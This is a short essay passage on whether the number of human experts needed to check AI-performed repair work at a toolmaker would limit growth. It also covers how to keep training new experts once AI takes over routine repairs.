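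The hardest objection to answer is that experts must check the AI's work, so the number of experts would again limit growth. If checking a job takes half as long as doing it, each expert can cover twice as much work. But if the work grows by 30% a year and the number of experts by 8%, experts become scarce again in just under four years. If checking takes a tenth as long, the gain lasts about 12 years. A toolmaker can extend this by checking fewer jobs as the AI builds a record of reliable work, much as managers do with a new engineer.

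Today's second-line engineers became experts by doing the ordinary repairs that AI would take over. A toolmaker that stopped giving people this work would save on training immediately, but might notice the shortage of experts only years later, when the current ones retired. To prevent this, it could keep some repairs for learners and have experts practise on staged faults, though this would slow some work down. It would no longer need this precaution if AI became reliable enough to work without expert checks, but it would need a long record of repairs to know that.
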